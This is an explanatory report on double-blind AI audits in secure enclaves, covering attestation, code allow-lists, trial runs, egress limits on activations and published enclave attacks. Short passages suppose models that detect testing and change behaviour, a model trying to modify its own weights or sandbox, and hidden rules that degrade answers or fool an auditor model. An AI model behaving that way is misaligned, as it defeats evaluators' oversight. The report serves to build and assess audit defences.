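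Readers also need to know which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed a conclusion. They also listed that evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions. Any evaluator could do this with little effort and without revealing anything confidential.

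An evaluator with a private benchmark should keep it off the developer's computers. The embedded teams at Anthropic and the trial researchers at OpenAI worked on company devices, which would expose any questions stored on them. If an embedded evaluator has access to training data, it can help protect the test by searching that data for questions it has already sent through the API. The search reveals nothing new because the developer has already received those questions.

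## Running a test that neither side can read

An evaluator can hide its questions from the developer without holding the weights if the questions and the weights both go into an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes an enclave as a protected slice of the processor and memory, isolated from the rest of the device, where software can decrypt and process data. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer sends the 1 TB of weights into the enclave and the evaluator sends the 1,000 questions. The model answers the questions there, and only the agreed result comes out.

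Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company and don't want that company to read their data. In an audit, the developer and the evaluator are both such customers, and each also needs to keep its data hidden from the other.

### Secrets in the chip

The protection depends on secret numbers, different for every chip, that the manufacturer burns into the processor at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key, with which it signs messages, and a public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each public key, so a remote evaluator can tell that a message came from a genuine chip and not a program imitating one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al.) acknowledges that this assurance would disappear if the secret numbers leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates.

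Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the key. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory. A cloud engineer who took out the memory or the disk therefore couldn't read the data.

Early enclaves protected a single program and had too little memory for most AI models. According to Schnabl and colleagues, newer designs such as Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a larger one and has its own operating system.

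### Checking the software from outside

Encryption keeps the cloud company out, but it doesn't stop the software inside the enclave from sending the data away. An administrator could also log in remotely and change the program after the evaluator had approved it. An enclave therefore runs a modified operating system that disables the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login, and its applications can't send messages freely. The firmware, operating system, container software and application form the trusted computing base, and a flaw in any of them could expose the secrets.

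The evaluator needs to know that the enclave is running exactly this software. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing control to it, so a change anywhere produces a different hash. The enclave puts these hashes, called measurements, into an attestation, a report signed with a key rooted in the chip. It also generates a new pair of encryption keys at startup and puts the public key in the report. The evaluator uses that key to set up the encrypted connection for its questions, so only the enclave that produced the report can read them.

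A dishonest operator could save the attestation of a properly configured enclave and present it again after changing the software. To prevent this, the evaluator sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before, and accepts only an attestation that contains it.

A matching hash is useful only if the evaluator knows which software it belongs to. Reproducible builds make this possible because the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. The evaluator, or someone it trusts, can compile the public source code, hash the result and compare it with the hash in the attestation. Every honest attempt gives the same hash, so one person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substitution.

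Nobody outside Intel or AMD can do this for the lowest layers, because the processor's microcode and security firmware are closed source. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little to an enclave user's dependence on the manufacturer, since the user already relies on it for the signature. The code is also identical for every customer, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

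The evaluator has five things to check before it sends any questions.

| Check on the attestation | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate | A report written by an ordinary computer |
| The report contains the evaluator's nonce | An old report from before a change |
| Every measurement matches the expected value | Different or altered software |
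| The encryption key is the one in the report | Sending the questions to another machine |
| The firmware is no older than an agreed version | A chip with known flaws that an update has fixed |

Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break such a system. They don't call it "trustless", but they say that a user who considers collusion unlikely can have high confidence in it. That confidence also depends on the hardware having no exploitable flaws, and researchers have broken several enclave designs.

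### Two users who don't trust each other

A single customer needs only to choose the software, check that the enclave is running it and send in the data. If there are two customers, software chosen by one could leak the other's data.

The simplest case is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short, public program that accepts two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check the attestation and send in their balances. Neither needs to trust the other, because both know everything the program can do.

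This works because the millionaires contribute only numbers. In an audit, the developer also contributes inference code and the evaluator often contributes grading code, and both may contain trade secrets. An evaluator that can't read the developer's code can't tell whether a hidden line copies the 1,000 questions to a Google or OpenAI server, and grading code that the developer can't read might copy the weights.

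Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that a model's inference code, even when secret, is a long series of calls to functions in public software libraries such as PyTorch and JAX. These functions add, multiply and rearrange grids of numbers, and the secret is how the developer combines them. The developer can therefore black out the confidential passages, as long as they call only functions on an agreed allow-list. The list includes adding two grids of numbers but excludes starting a server, opening a network connection, or writing data to a place from which other software would send it out.

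OpenMined, the non-profit that develops this software, supplies two tools. PySyft handles code submission and approval, and syft-restrict checks that the blacked-out passages call only permitted functions. The evaluator sees the visible code and an attestation that the hidden parts passed the check. It therefore knows that the hidden code has no direct way to send the questions out, but not what that code computes.

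The evaluator can black out parts of its grading code on the same terms, but it needs a stricter list. The evaluator will usually receive the result, and ordinary arithmetic could copy part of the weights into it, so the parties also have to limit what the result may contain.

An allow-list protects confidentiality better than it protects veracity. Additions and multiplications are enough to build a hidden rule that makes a model refuse more often or give worse answers to questions about chemistry. The attestation would correctly identify this code, and the allow-list would accept it. The evaluator could look for such a rule by choosing questions it doesn't mind revealing, sending them to both the enclave and the public API, and comparing the answers.

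### A double-blind run, step by step

Trask and colleagues describe a procedure in seven steps. Applied to the running example, it works like this:

1. The developer prepares the weights and inference code. The evaluator prepares the 1,000 questions and the grading code. Both confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One party launches the enclave, usually at a cloud company, and pays for it. As host, it gains the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
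3. Each party separately requests an attestation and checks it.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock version of its secret. The developer might supply a tiny model with random weights that takes in and returns text in the same way as the real one, and the evaluator might supply five invented questions in the right format. Each side downloads the other's mock and uses it to test its own code. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
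5. Both sides upload their real files and their code, with any passages they want to hide blacked out, over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code, checks that the hidden parts passed the allow-list, and sends its approval to the enclave.
7. The enclave runs the test only after it has both approvals. It sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed when they submitted the code, and the host shuts it down.

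The weights and questions arrive in step 5, before either side has approved the other's code. This is safe only because PySyft, which is part of the software both parties checked in step 3, won't run code unless both have approved it. If they check the attestation carelessly, the later approvals offer little protection.

Either side can host the test. If the developer hosts, it could stop a test it disliked, but the evaluator would notice. The parties should still agree in advance what happens after an interruption, since a host could otherwise restart the test with a different version of the model.

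In the basic design, only aggregate figures leave the enclave, so the developer in the example might learn that its model answered 700 questions correctly without learning which ones. Some tests also require sending the model's answers to the evaluator, such as when a person has to grade long answers.

### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial of this procedure, a joint test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2, an old, openly available model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

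Anthropic and the institute each set up a server that held its own files and a mock version of them. The enclave was a third machine, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. According to the report, the H100 was the first GPU (the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI) to support enclaves. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked the attestation.

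A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mock files and submitted it with rules on its inputs, its outputs and when it could run. Staff on both sides reviewed the code and signed it without seeing the other side's files. They could also read a log of every action in the project. The enclave then loaded the real files, ran the model, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Loading the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving the computation.

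The timing is a useful baseline, but the trial had easier conditions than a real audit would have. The participants reviewed code for a tiny test of a public model, and no company stood to lose anything. Trask and colleagues also let the outside researcher see the model's full architecture, which a developer with a commercial model wouldn't accept. Since both sides could read all the code, the trial didn't test whether an allow-list could replace a full review.

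Participants said the process included too much technical detail. They wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without listing the certificates behind it.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues set out to measure what an enclave audit costs and whether it produces normal scores. Their design, *Attestable Audits*, also differs from OpenMined's in who reads the test. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and test code beforehand, so at least one party besides the auditor has examined them, but the developer never sees them.

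The enclave first publishes an attestation with its public key. The developer and the auditor each encrypt their files with that key and send them to the enclave. The enclave then runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents either side's code from interfering with the software that measures and signs the result. It publishes one aggregate result and an attestation in a public log. Later users can look up the result and check which model and test it belongs to.

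In the paper's text, the attestation ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. In the appendix's pseudocode, however, the enclave signs only the hashes and publishes the result separately. Anyone building the system should follow the text, because if the signature doesn't cover the result, a dishonest operator could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. It used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the trillion in the running example. The researchers still compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter to fit the available memory. They tested it on four machines with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table gives the speed in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

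| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per parameter | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

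The paper says that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, but that figure is for the ordinary four-core machine ($2.61 / $0.12). Based on the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12).

Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the unprotected machine. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much per token, mainly because Amazon's system requires a larger machine and leaves part of it outside the enclave.

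Generating 100-token answers to all 1,000 questions would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in this enclave, compared with eight minutes and 12 cents on the GPU. A model that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer would need about 63 days, so an enclave without a GPU is practical only for small models and short answers.

The enclave doesn't seem to have affected the scores. On the three machines that ran the compressed model, it answered between 48.6% and 52.6% of the 500 general-knowledge questions correctly. A score near 50% on that many questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the researchers attribute the small differences to randomness in how the model picks words.

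If a model is too large to audit in an enclave, the developer can have the enclave compress it and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that the compressed model came from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the developer could then serve the full model and present the audit of the compressed one as a valid approximation. The 7.5-point gap between the compressed and 16-bit models is a reason for caution, although compression explains only part of it. A report on such an audit should attribute the score to the compressed model.

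### The 2026 pilot

Two years after the rehearsal, Google DeepMind put a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into an enclave for two outside organisations to evaluate with secret tests. The evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the evaluations on 27 August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*.

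AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, the safety benchmark run by MLCommons. They came from a reserve set that no model had processed, so they couldn't have leaked through an earlier test. Suppliers had written them under non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups hadn't seen them. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

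The enclave was a single machine on Google Cloud. Intel's TDX protected its main memory, and the model ran in protected mode on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. Google streamed in the uncompressed weights and used its own software to serve the model over a local connection between programs on the same machine, so the prompts didn't have to cross a network. PySyft managed the submissions and approvals.

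AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises a report by AVERI's Carly Tryens. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind couldn't see the answers either.

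Nobody published a safety score, and Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts the evaluators used, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure works but doesn't show how safe Flash-Lite is. If AVERI had published a score, readers would have had to trust AVERI's grading, which its staff appear to have done outside the enclave. An attestation could have covered the model and the answers, but not a person's judgement of whether an answer was harmful.

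Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work. It accepts no cash from frontier AI companies, but it does accept free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### Where the pilot fell short of the design

The pilot implemented the allow-list less fully than any other part of the design. To apply it to all the inference code, Google would have had to run Flash-Lite using only functions from public libraries. The team judged this too large an engineering task and left some of Google's proprietary functions in place. AVERI could not inspect all the code or rely on the allow-list to cover the rest. Google told AVERI about this in advance, and AVERI accepted it.

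The builds were also not fully reproducible. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical file. AVERI could check that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but couldn't rebuild that version to confirm what was in it.

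Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. In the usual account, an enclave keeps out the cloud company, which would have to collude with the chip manufacturer to get in. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, the party that wasn't supposed to read the prompts. It had also built the operating system and supplied code that the evaluator couldn't read.

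Isaac and colleagues state that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but the technical paper supports a weaker claim. Google would have had to subvert its own published system to read the prompts, which is far less likely than a prompt ending up in a log by accident. The pilot was therefore a clear improvement on a promise not to keep API data, though it protected better against mistakes than against a developer determined to cheat.

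Trask and colleagues report these shortcomings and plan to address them. An evaluator that wanted stronger assurance now could ask for a different cloud company, or for an attestation service that the developer doesn't run. The 2024 rehearsal had both, since neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the cloud or the attestation service.

### What the pilot was first at

The claims to be first differ slightly. AVERI's title, as MINT Research gives it, claims the first double-blind evaluation of "a proprietary language model". Google DeepMind and OpenMined add that the model is "frontier-class".

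AVERI's narrower version is well supported. OpenMined says that the 2024 test missed the central milestone, in which two organisations protect real secrets from each other. Schnabl and colleagues used an open model and public benchmarks. Trask and colleagues do cite a closely related case from medicine, in which MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI on patient data that stays in the hospital, evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google Cloud system. Enclaves had therefore hosted protected models before, but not to test a commercial language model on another organisation's closed benchmark.

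Calling Flash-Lite "frontier-class" is generous, because Google had more capable models in the same Gemini 2.5 family. When the stable version came out in July 2025, a year before the pilot, Google described it as the family's fastest and cheapest model. *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the family, explains that the smaller models use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Flash-Lite is still a commercial product with weights worth protecting.

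### From one GPU to a frontier model

The pilot's H100 could hold at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or 40 billion at two bytes. The model in the running example needs at least 13 such chips. A server usually holds eight, so the model would have to run across two or more servers.

An enclave protects data inside a chip and its memory, but a model spread over many chips constantly passes activations between them. Those links need encryption too, and every machine has to provide proof of what it is running. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology. In 2026, Trask and colleagues still named encrypted clusters of H100 and newer B200 chips as the next milestone.

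The 2024 report warned that even if the links between GPUs are encrypted, the timing of messages could reveal proprietary information about a model. It also raised more ordinary questions, such as how to schedule a large job across a cluster, track its progress and divide the bill.

Trask and colleagues estimated that computing speed would fall by less than 5%, based on NVIDIA's tests of the H100 rather than measurements from the pilot. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system with enclave-capable GPUs to have an overhead of around five times. Neither estimate comes from an audit of a model spread over many machines, and tests that read a model's activations may cause a greater slowdown.

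In both OpenMined trials, people were a bigger obstacle than computing power. The main burdens in the 2026 pilot were legal agreements and code review. Code review will probably be harder for larger models, because developers write more of their own code to run them efficiently, and the allow-list can't cover proprietary functions. Participants in 2024 asked for something as simple as a lock icon, which the 2026 paper still describes as a long-term goal.

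Demand for such audits may soon grow because, from January 2028, an Illinois statute will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. MINT Research reports AVERI's complaint that such rules require security and privacy but include little guidance on how to achieve them.

Isaac and colleagues see the greatest value in sensitive tests, such as those for cyberattack skills or those that government bodies run. The pilot involved only prompts and answers, but many of these tests give the model software tools and a simulated network to attack. All of that would also have to run inside the enclave, so both sides would have more software to review.

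Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help contain a model during such a test. They write that if the model tried to change its own weights or sandbox, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. The measurements in their design wouldn't be enough for this, because they hash each layer only as it loads. The enclave would also need software that keeps measuring while the model runs and that the model can't switch off.

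## Leaks, hardware failures and who must be trusted

Even a flawless enclave can leak data through the output the parties allow. Suppose the evaluator's grading code returns 10 KB of results from each run, enough for the score and a few pages of statistics. Malicious grading code could fill that space with pieces of the weights. Copying all 1 TB of the weights would take 10¹² / 10⁴ = 100 million runs, or about 190 years at one run a minute.

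The same limit does little to protect the questions, which fill only 1 MB. If the developer also received 10 KB per run, its hidden inference code could leak ten questions per run and the whole test in 100 runs. If the developer received only the number of correct answers, at ten bits per run, the code would need 800,000 runs and would have to distort the score each time. The parties should therefore set a separate limit for each recipient, with a much tighter one for the developer.

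### Tests that read the model's internals

Some models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so their answers alone may mislead. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as a reason for evaluators to look inside the model. But activations take far more space than answers. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte values per token, one token yields 100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes, or 2 MB. A million tokens yield 2 TB, twice the size of the weights. The running example would produce that much in one run if its 1,000 questions averaged 1,000 tokens each, including the answers.

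Activations can reveal a model's weights. A layer multiplies the activations it receives by large grids of weights. Someone who had the inputs and outputs of one 10,000 by 10,000 grid could write an equation for each output, and 10,000 sufficiently different tokens would give them enough equations to solve for all 100 million weights. A real layer has several grids with other operations between them, which makes the calculation much harder, but a developer would still be unwise to hand over terabytes of activations.

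An egress limit restricts what may leave the enclave and how much. The simplest way to meet a tight limit is to analyse the activations inside the enclave and send out only the findings. The table shows the difference this makes for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection tests used that many transcripts.

| What leaves the enclave | Amount of data |
|---|---|
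| Activations from all 100 layers | 6 TB |
| Activations from one layer | 60 GB |
| One layer's activations, averaged over each transcript | 60 MB |
| A four-byte lie-detector score for each transcript | 12 KB |

The limit should cover the whole audit, because an evaluator could get around a per-run limit by running the test more often. A 100 MB limit, for example, would equal 0.01% of the weights. It would allow the averages in the third row but not the raw activations of even one layer.

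Tight limits make it harder for the evaluator to explore. An evaluator looking for a hidden objective may not know which layer or pattern matters until it has seen some of the data. If the developer must approve more code for every new idea, a short audit may end before the evaluator finds anything.

*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a design by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, that is meant to allow such work. The evaluator can record activations, change them to steer the model, and calculate how a change in the input would alter the output. In models that send different tokens to different parts of the network, called "experts", the evaluator can also see which experts handle each token. Access controls determine which data the evaluator can reach. Egress controls restrict and monitor what it exports, though the post doesn't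 give a limit in bytes.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar architecture, in which a standard interface gives evaluators signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. All exports go through a controlled channel to limit how much anyone could extract. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready, but developers and evaluators still have to build and test the interface. Until they do, nobody can be sure that the permitted signals don't together reveal more than the designers intended.

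### The trial on GLM-5.1

Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters. The test ran on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, whereas the Google DeepMind pilot used one GPU. The team read the activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that works with vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

At two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.1 would need about 1.5 TB of memory, more than the 1.1 TB on eight H200s. The standard setup in vLLM's *GLM-5.1* splits the two-byte version across two servers. The trial therefore presumably used a compressed version, and it didn't show how to protect a model split across several machines.

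McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave service, so they have an interest in a good result. They report that the enclave made GLM-5.1 6.7% slower in normal use and 33.4% slower with the probes attached. They also publish the timings below, which give somewhat higher figures and seem to come from another, unnamed model.

| How the model ran | Without protection | In the enclave | Added by the enclave |
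|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| One instruction at a time, no probes | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One instruction at a time, with probes | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The second row shows the cause of the slowdown. A GPU needs hundreds of instructions from the main processor to produce one token. Normally vLLM records the sequence of instructions once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The probes are small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs, and a replay would skip them. vllm-lens therefore turns the recording off, so the processor has to send every instruction separately.

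An enclave slows this further because it encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU. The GPU itself calculates at nearly full speed. A benchmark study, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), also traced most of the slowdown to that traffic. Turning off the recording adds 33.1% even without any probes, so the probes add only a few percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording all the layers except those the evaluator is reading, but nobody had tried this when they wrote.

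These percentages compare an enclave with an unprotected machine running in the same slow mode. Compared with an ordinary run on an unprotected machine, the test with probes took almost five times as long (2.168 s / 0.445 s). Most of that slowdown comes from the way vllm-lens reads activations and would occur on any machine. A fivefold slowdown is manageable for 1,000 questions, but it matters to an evaluator with only four days.

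The trial used GLM-5.1, whose weights are public, so it put no developer's secret weights at risk. It shows that the tool works in an enclave at a tolerable speed, but not that the egress controls would stop a determined thief. Alejandro Tlaie Boria, who did the research at Pour Demain, has led OpenMined's AI-audits work since September 2026, which makes it more likely that somebody will combine these probes with the approval process from the Google DeepMind pilot.

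### A model as the auditor

An enclave can also hold a model that does the auditing, called an auditor in a box. Suppose a developer has promised not to train on its customers' conversations, and an auditor wants to check the training records without reading them. The two sides choose an openly available model, then sign a plan that sets out its instructions, the records it will read and the answers it may give. The developer encrypts the records so that only the enclave can open them. The model reads them there, and the enclave releases a verdict.

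If the verdict is a single yes or no each week, the developer discloses at most 52 bits a year. Ordinary code in the enclave can enforce that limit by rejecting anything except "yes" or "no", no matter how the model behaves.

Both sides can examine an open model beforehand. If only the auditor knew the model, the auditor could have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever the records mentioned a certain trade secret. But a developer with a copy can try different passages of text until one makes the model answer "no", then hide that passage in the records. The plan can include a second check for such passages, though the developer may be able to practise against that too.

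The model will also make mistakes. A wrongly accused developer can submit more records or propose a follow-up question, which the enclave handles under the same rules. The enclave should log every appeal, since a dishonest developer could keep changing its evidence slightly until an appeal succeeds.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) uses a secret model instead. The model assesses applicants' proposals inside the enclave, which signs the assessment before releasing it. Keeping the model secret makes it harder for applicants to practise against it, but they have to trust whoever chose it.

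A larger weakness is that the developer supplies the records. The model may correctly find no customer conversations in one set of training data while the developer trains on a different set. Someone with wider access to the company, such as an embedded evaluator, has to check regularly that the enclave receives the real records.

The same arrangement could ease the conflict over data retention at AI companies. A developer could keep encrypted logs that only an enclave can open, and search them for agreed kinds of misuse without letting staff read them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, questions whether privacy and verification have to conflict. But users of an enclave have to trust the chip, and several research groups have shown that this trust can be misplaced.

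### What researchers have broken

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that worked against Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. These two technologies protect most enclaves of the kind an audit would use. The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). With those keys, they could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs.

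Anyone with an attestation key can sign a false report about what an enclave is running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how researchers forged an Intel attestation with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. An evaluator who checked only the signature and trust level would have accepted it. Comparing the measurements with the expected values would have exposed this forgery, but an attacker with the key could copy the expected values into the report.

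Two other attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, affected servers with an older type of memory. In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, which works against Intel's TDX and SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the researchers gained full control of machines protected by TDX and could forge attestations. The damage on AMD's chips was more limited.

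These attacks need physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD say the technology isn't meant to withstand such attacks. Neither company plans a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media, and the DDRop researchers say a simple software patch can't solve the problem they found. The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears hackers on the internet, but much less reassuring in an audit, where one party may own the building that houses the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a cloud company normally has that too.

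Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) summarises the RAND Corporation's five security levels for model weights. The top two are for models with dangerous capabilities, whose weights governments might try to steal. RAND strongly recommends enclaves for these models, but requires that they include protection against physical attacks. An Intel or AMD enclave doesn't meet that requirement by itself, so developers would also need to keep the hardware for these models in locked, guarded rooms.

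Other flaws need no physical access. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers disclosed one that let a dishonest cloud company read and change the memory of machines protected by SEV-SNP, and forge their attestations. The attack succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and issued firmware updates. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists an earlier flaw, which Google found in February 2025, that let an attacker load altered microcode onto AMD chips.

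Rejecting outdated firmware doesn't protect an evaluator against a flaw that nobody has announced. ETH Zurich told AMD about the problem in August 2025, eight months before the public learned of it. Anyone who ran an audit on the affected chips in the meantime could have made every recommended check and still received a false attestation.

An evaluator might check a genuine enclave and still send its questions to a different, compromised machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The problem affected working products, including the system Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp. Finding the enclave's encryption key in the attestation is therefore weaker evidence than it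 seems that the evaluator is connected to that enclave.

Attestation shows what software a machine is running but not where the machine is. If thieves extract the key from one genuine chip, they can use it to impersonate a trustworthy enclave from anywhere. The parties can reduce this risk by recording the identity of the chip they have agreed to use and rejecting attestations from any other.

### Who would have to cheat

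TEE.fail showed that a cloud company willing to tamper with its own servers could break an enclave without the chip manufacturer's help. Trask and colleagues' case for enclaves is therefore too optimistic, because it assumes the two companies would have to collude.

In the 2026 pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer, so its staff could have tampered with the servers in its own data centre without help from Intel or NVIDIA. Its hidden code, its attestation service and an operating system that nobody else could rebuild gave it three more possible routes to the prompts. There is no evidence that Google used any of these routes. Each would have required staff to cheat deliberately and keep it secret, and if they had been discovered, Google could have lost the trust of every customer that uses its enclaves. Google would have gained a set of safety prompts that the evaluators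 can replace. MINT Research quotes MLCommons as saying that it built AILuminate with reserve prompts "to allow for prompt rotation".

The evaluators were therefore trusting Google to be honest, and trusting Intel and NVIDIA to have kept their signing keys safe and made no serious firmware mistakes. That was reasonable for prompts of this kind, but it would be unwise for a government's classified test of cyberattack skills, which could do harm if it leaked and would be expensive to replace.

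Google took less risk because its weights stayed in its own cloud, so the pilot doesn't show whether a developer would trust an enclave in someone else's building. The table lists who could break an audit under different arrangements, assuming the chip makers are honest, both sides have reviewed all the code, and anyone who controls the building can carry out a physical attack.

| Who controls the server | Who could read the questions | Who could copy the weights |
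|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer alone | An outsider with help from the developer's staff |
| The evaluator | An outsider with help from the evaluator's staff | The evaluator alone |
| A separate cloud company | The cloud company, or the developer with its help | The cloud company, or the evaluator with its help |
| Both sides together | Someone who gets past both sides' guards | Someone who gets past both sides' guards |

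Moving the test to a separate cloud company means that neither the developer nor the evaluator can cheat alone, but it gives the cloud company a chance to steal both the weights and the test. Some cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that it is hard for outsiders to verify how well a cloud company restricts its own staff. Amazon had a third party check the restrictions in its Nitro system, which provides more assurance than a promise from Amazon but requires trust in the third party.

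### The comparison with warhead inspection

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. When one country agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead, another may send inspectors to check that the container really holds one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but its full readings would also reveal how the warhead works. The host country must know that the instrument won't disclose that information, and the inspectors must know that its results are accurate.

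The usual solution is an information barrier, which takes the detector's readings and shows only a green or a red light, an egress limit of one bit. The two sides must still settle who builds the instrument. The host will suspect that an instrument built by the inspectors contains a hidden recorder, and the inspectors will suspect that one built by the host always shows green. The inspectors also can't take the instrument home to examine it, because it may still hold secret readings.

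One way out is to build several identical instruments and let the inspectors choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. The same could work for servers. Suppose the developer supplies ten, and the evaluator picks one for the test and has two of the others taken apart. If the developer has rigged one server, it has a 10% chance that the evaluator will use that one. Rigging more servers makes it likelier that the evaluator will use a rigged one, but also that the inspection will find one. The developer's best choice is to rig three, which gives it a 17.5% chance of cheating undetected:

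3/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.175

The first fraction is the chance that the evaluator uses a rigged server, and the other two are the chances that the first and second inspected servers are clean. If the evaluator has all nine remaining servers inspected, the developer's chance of cheating undetected falls to 10%.

The calculation assumes that an inspection always finds the tampering. Designers can make this realistic for a warhead instrument by building it from a few simple parts. But a modern processor has billions of transistors and secret firmware, and few laboratories could check one. An altered circuit board is easier to find than an altered chip, so random inspection would help more against tampering by the cloud company than by a dishonest manufacturer.

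An AI audit is also harder than a warhead inspection because it may have to protect two secrets, the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions. Warhead inspectors can usually show the host their method. A score with supporting statistics also contains far more than one bit of information.

### Neutral sites, shared control and a second vendor

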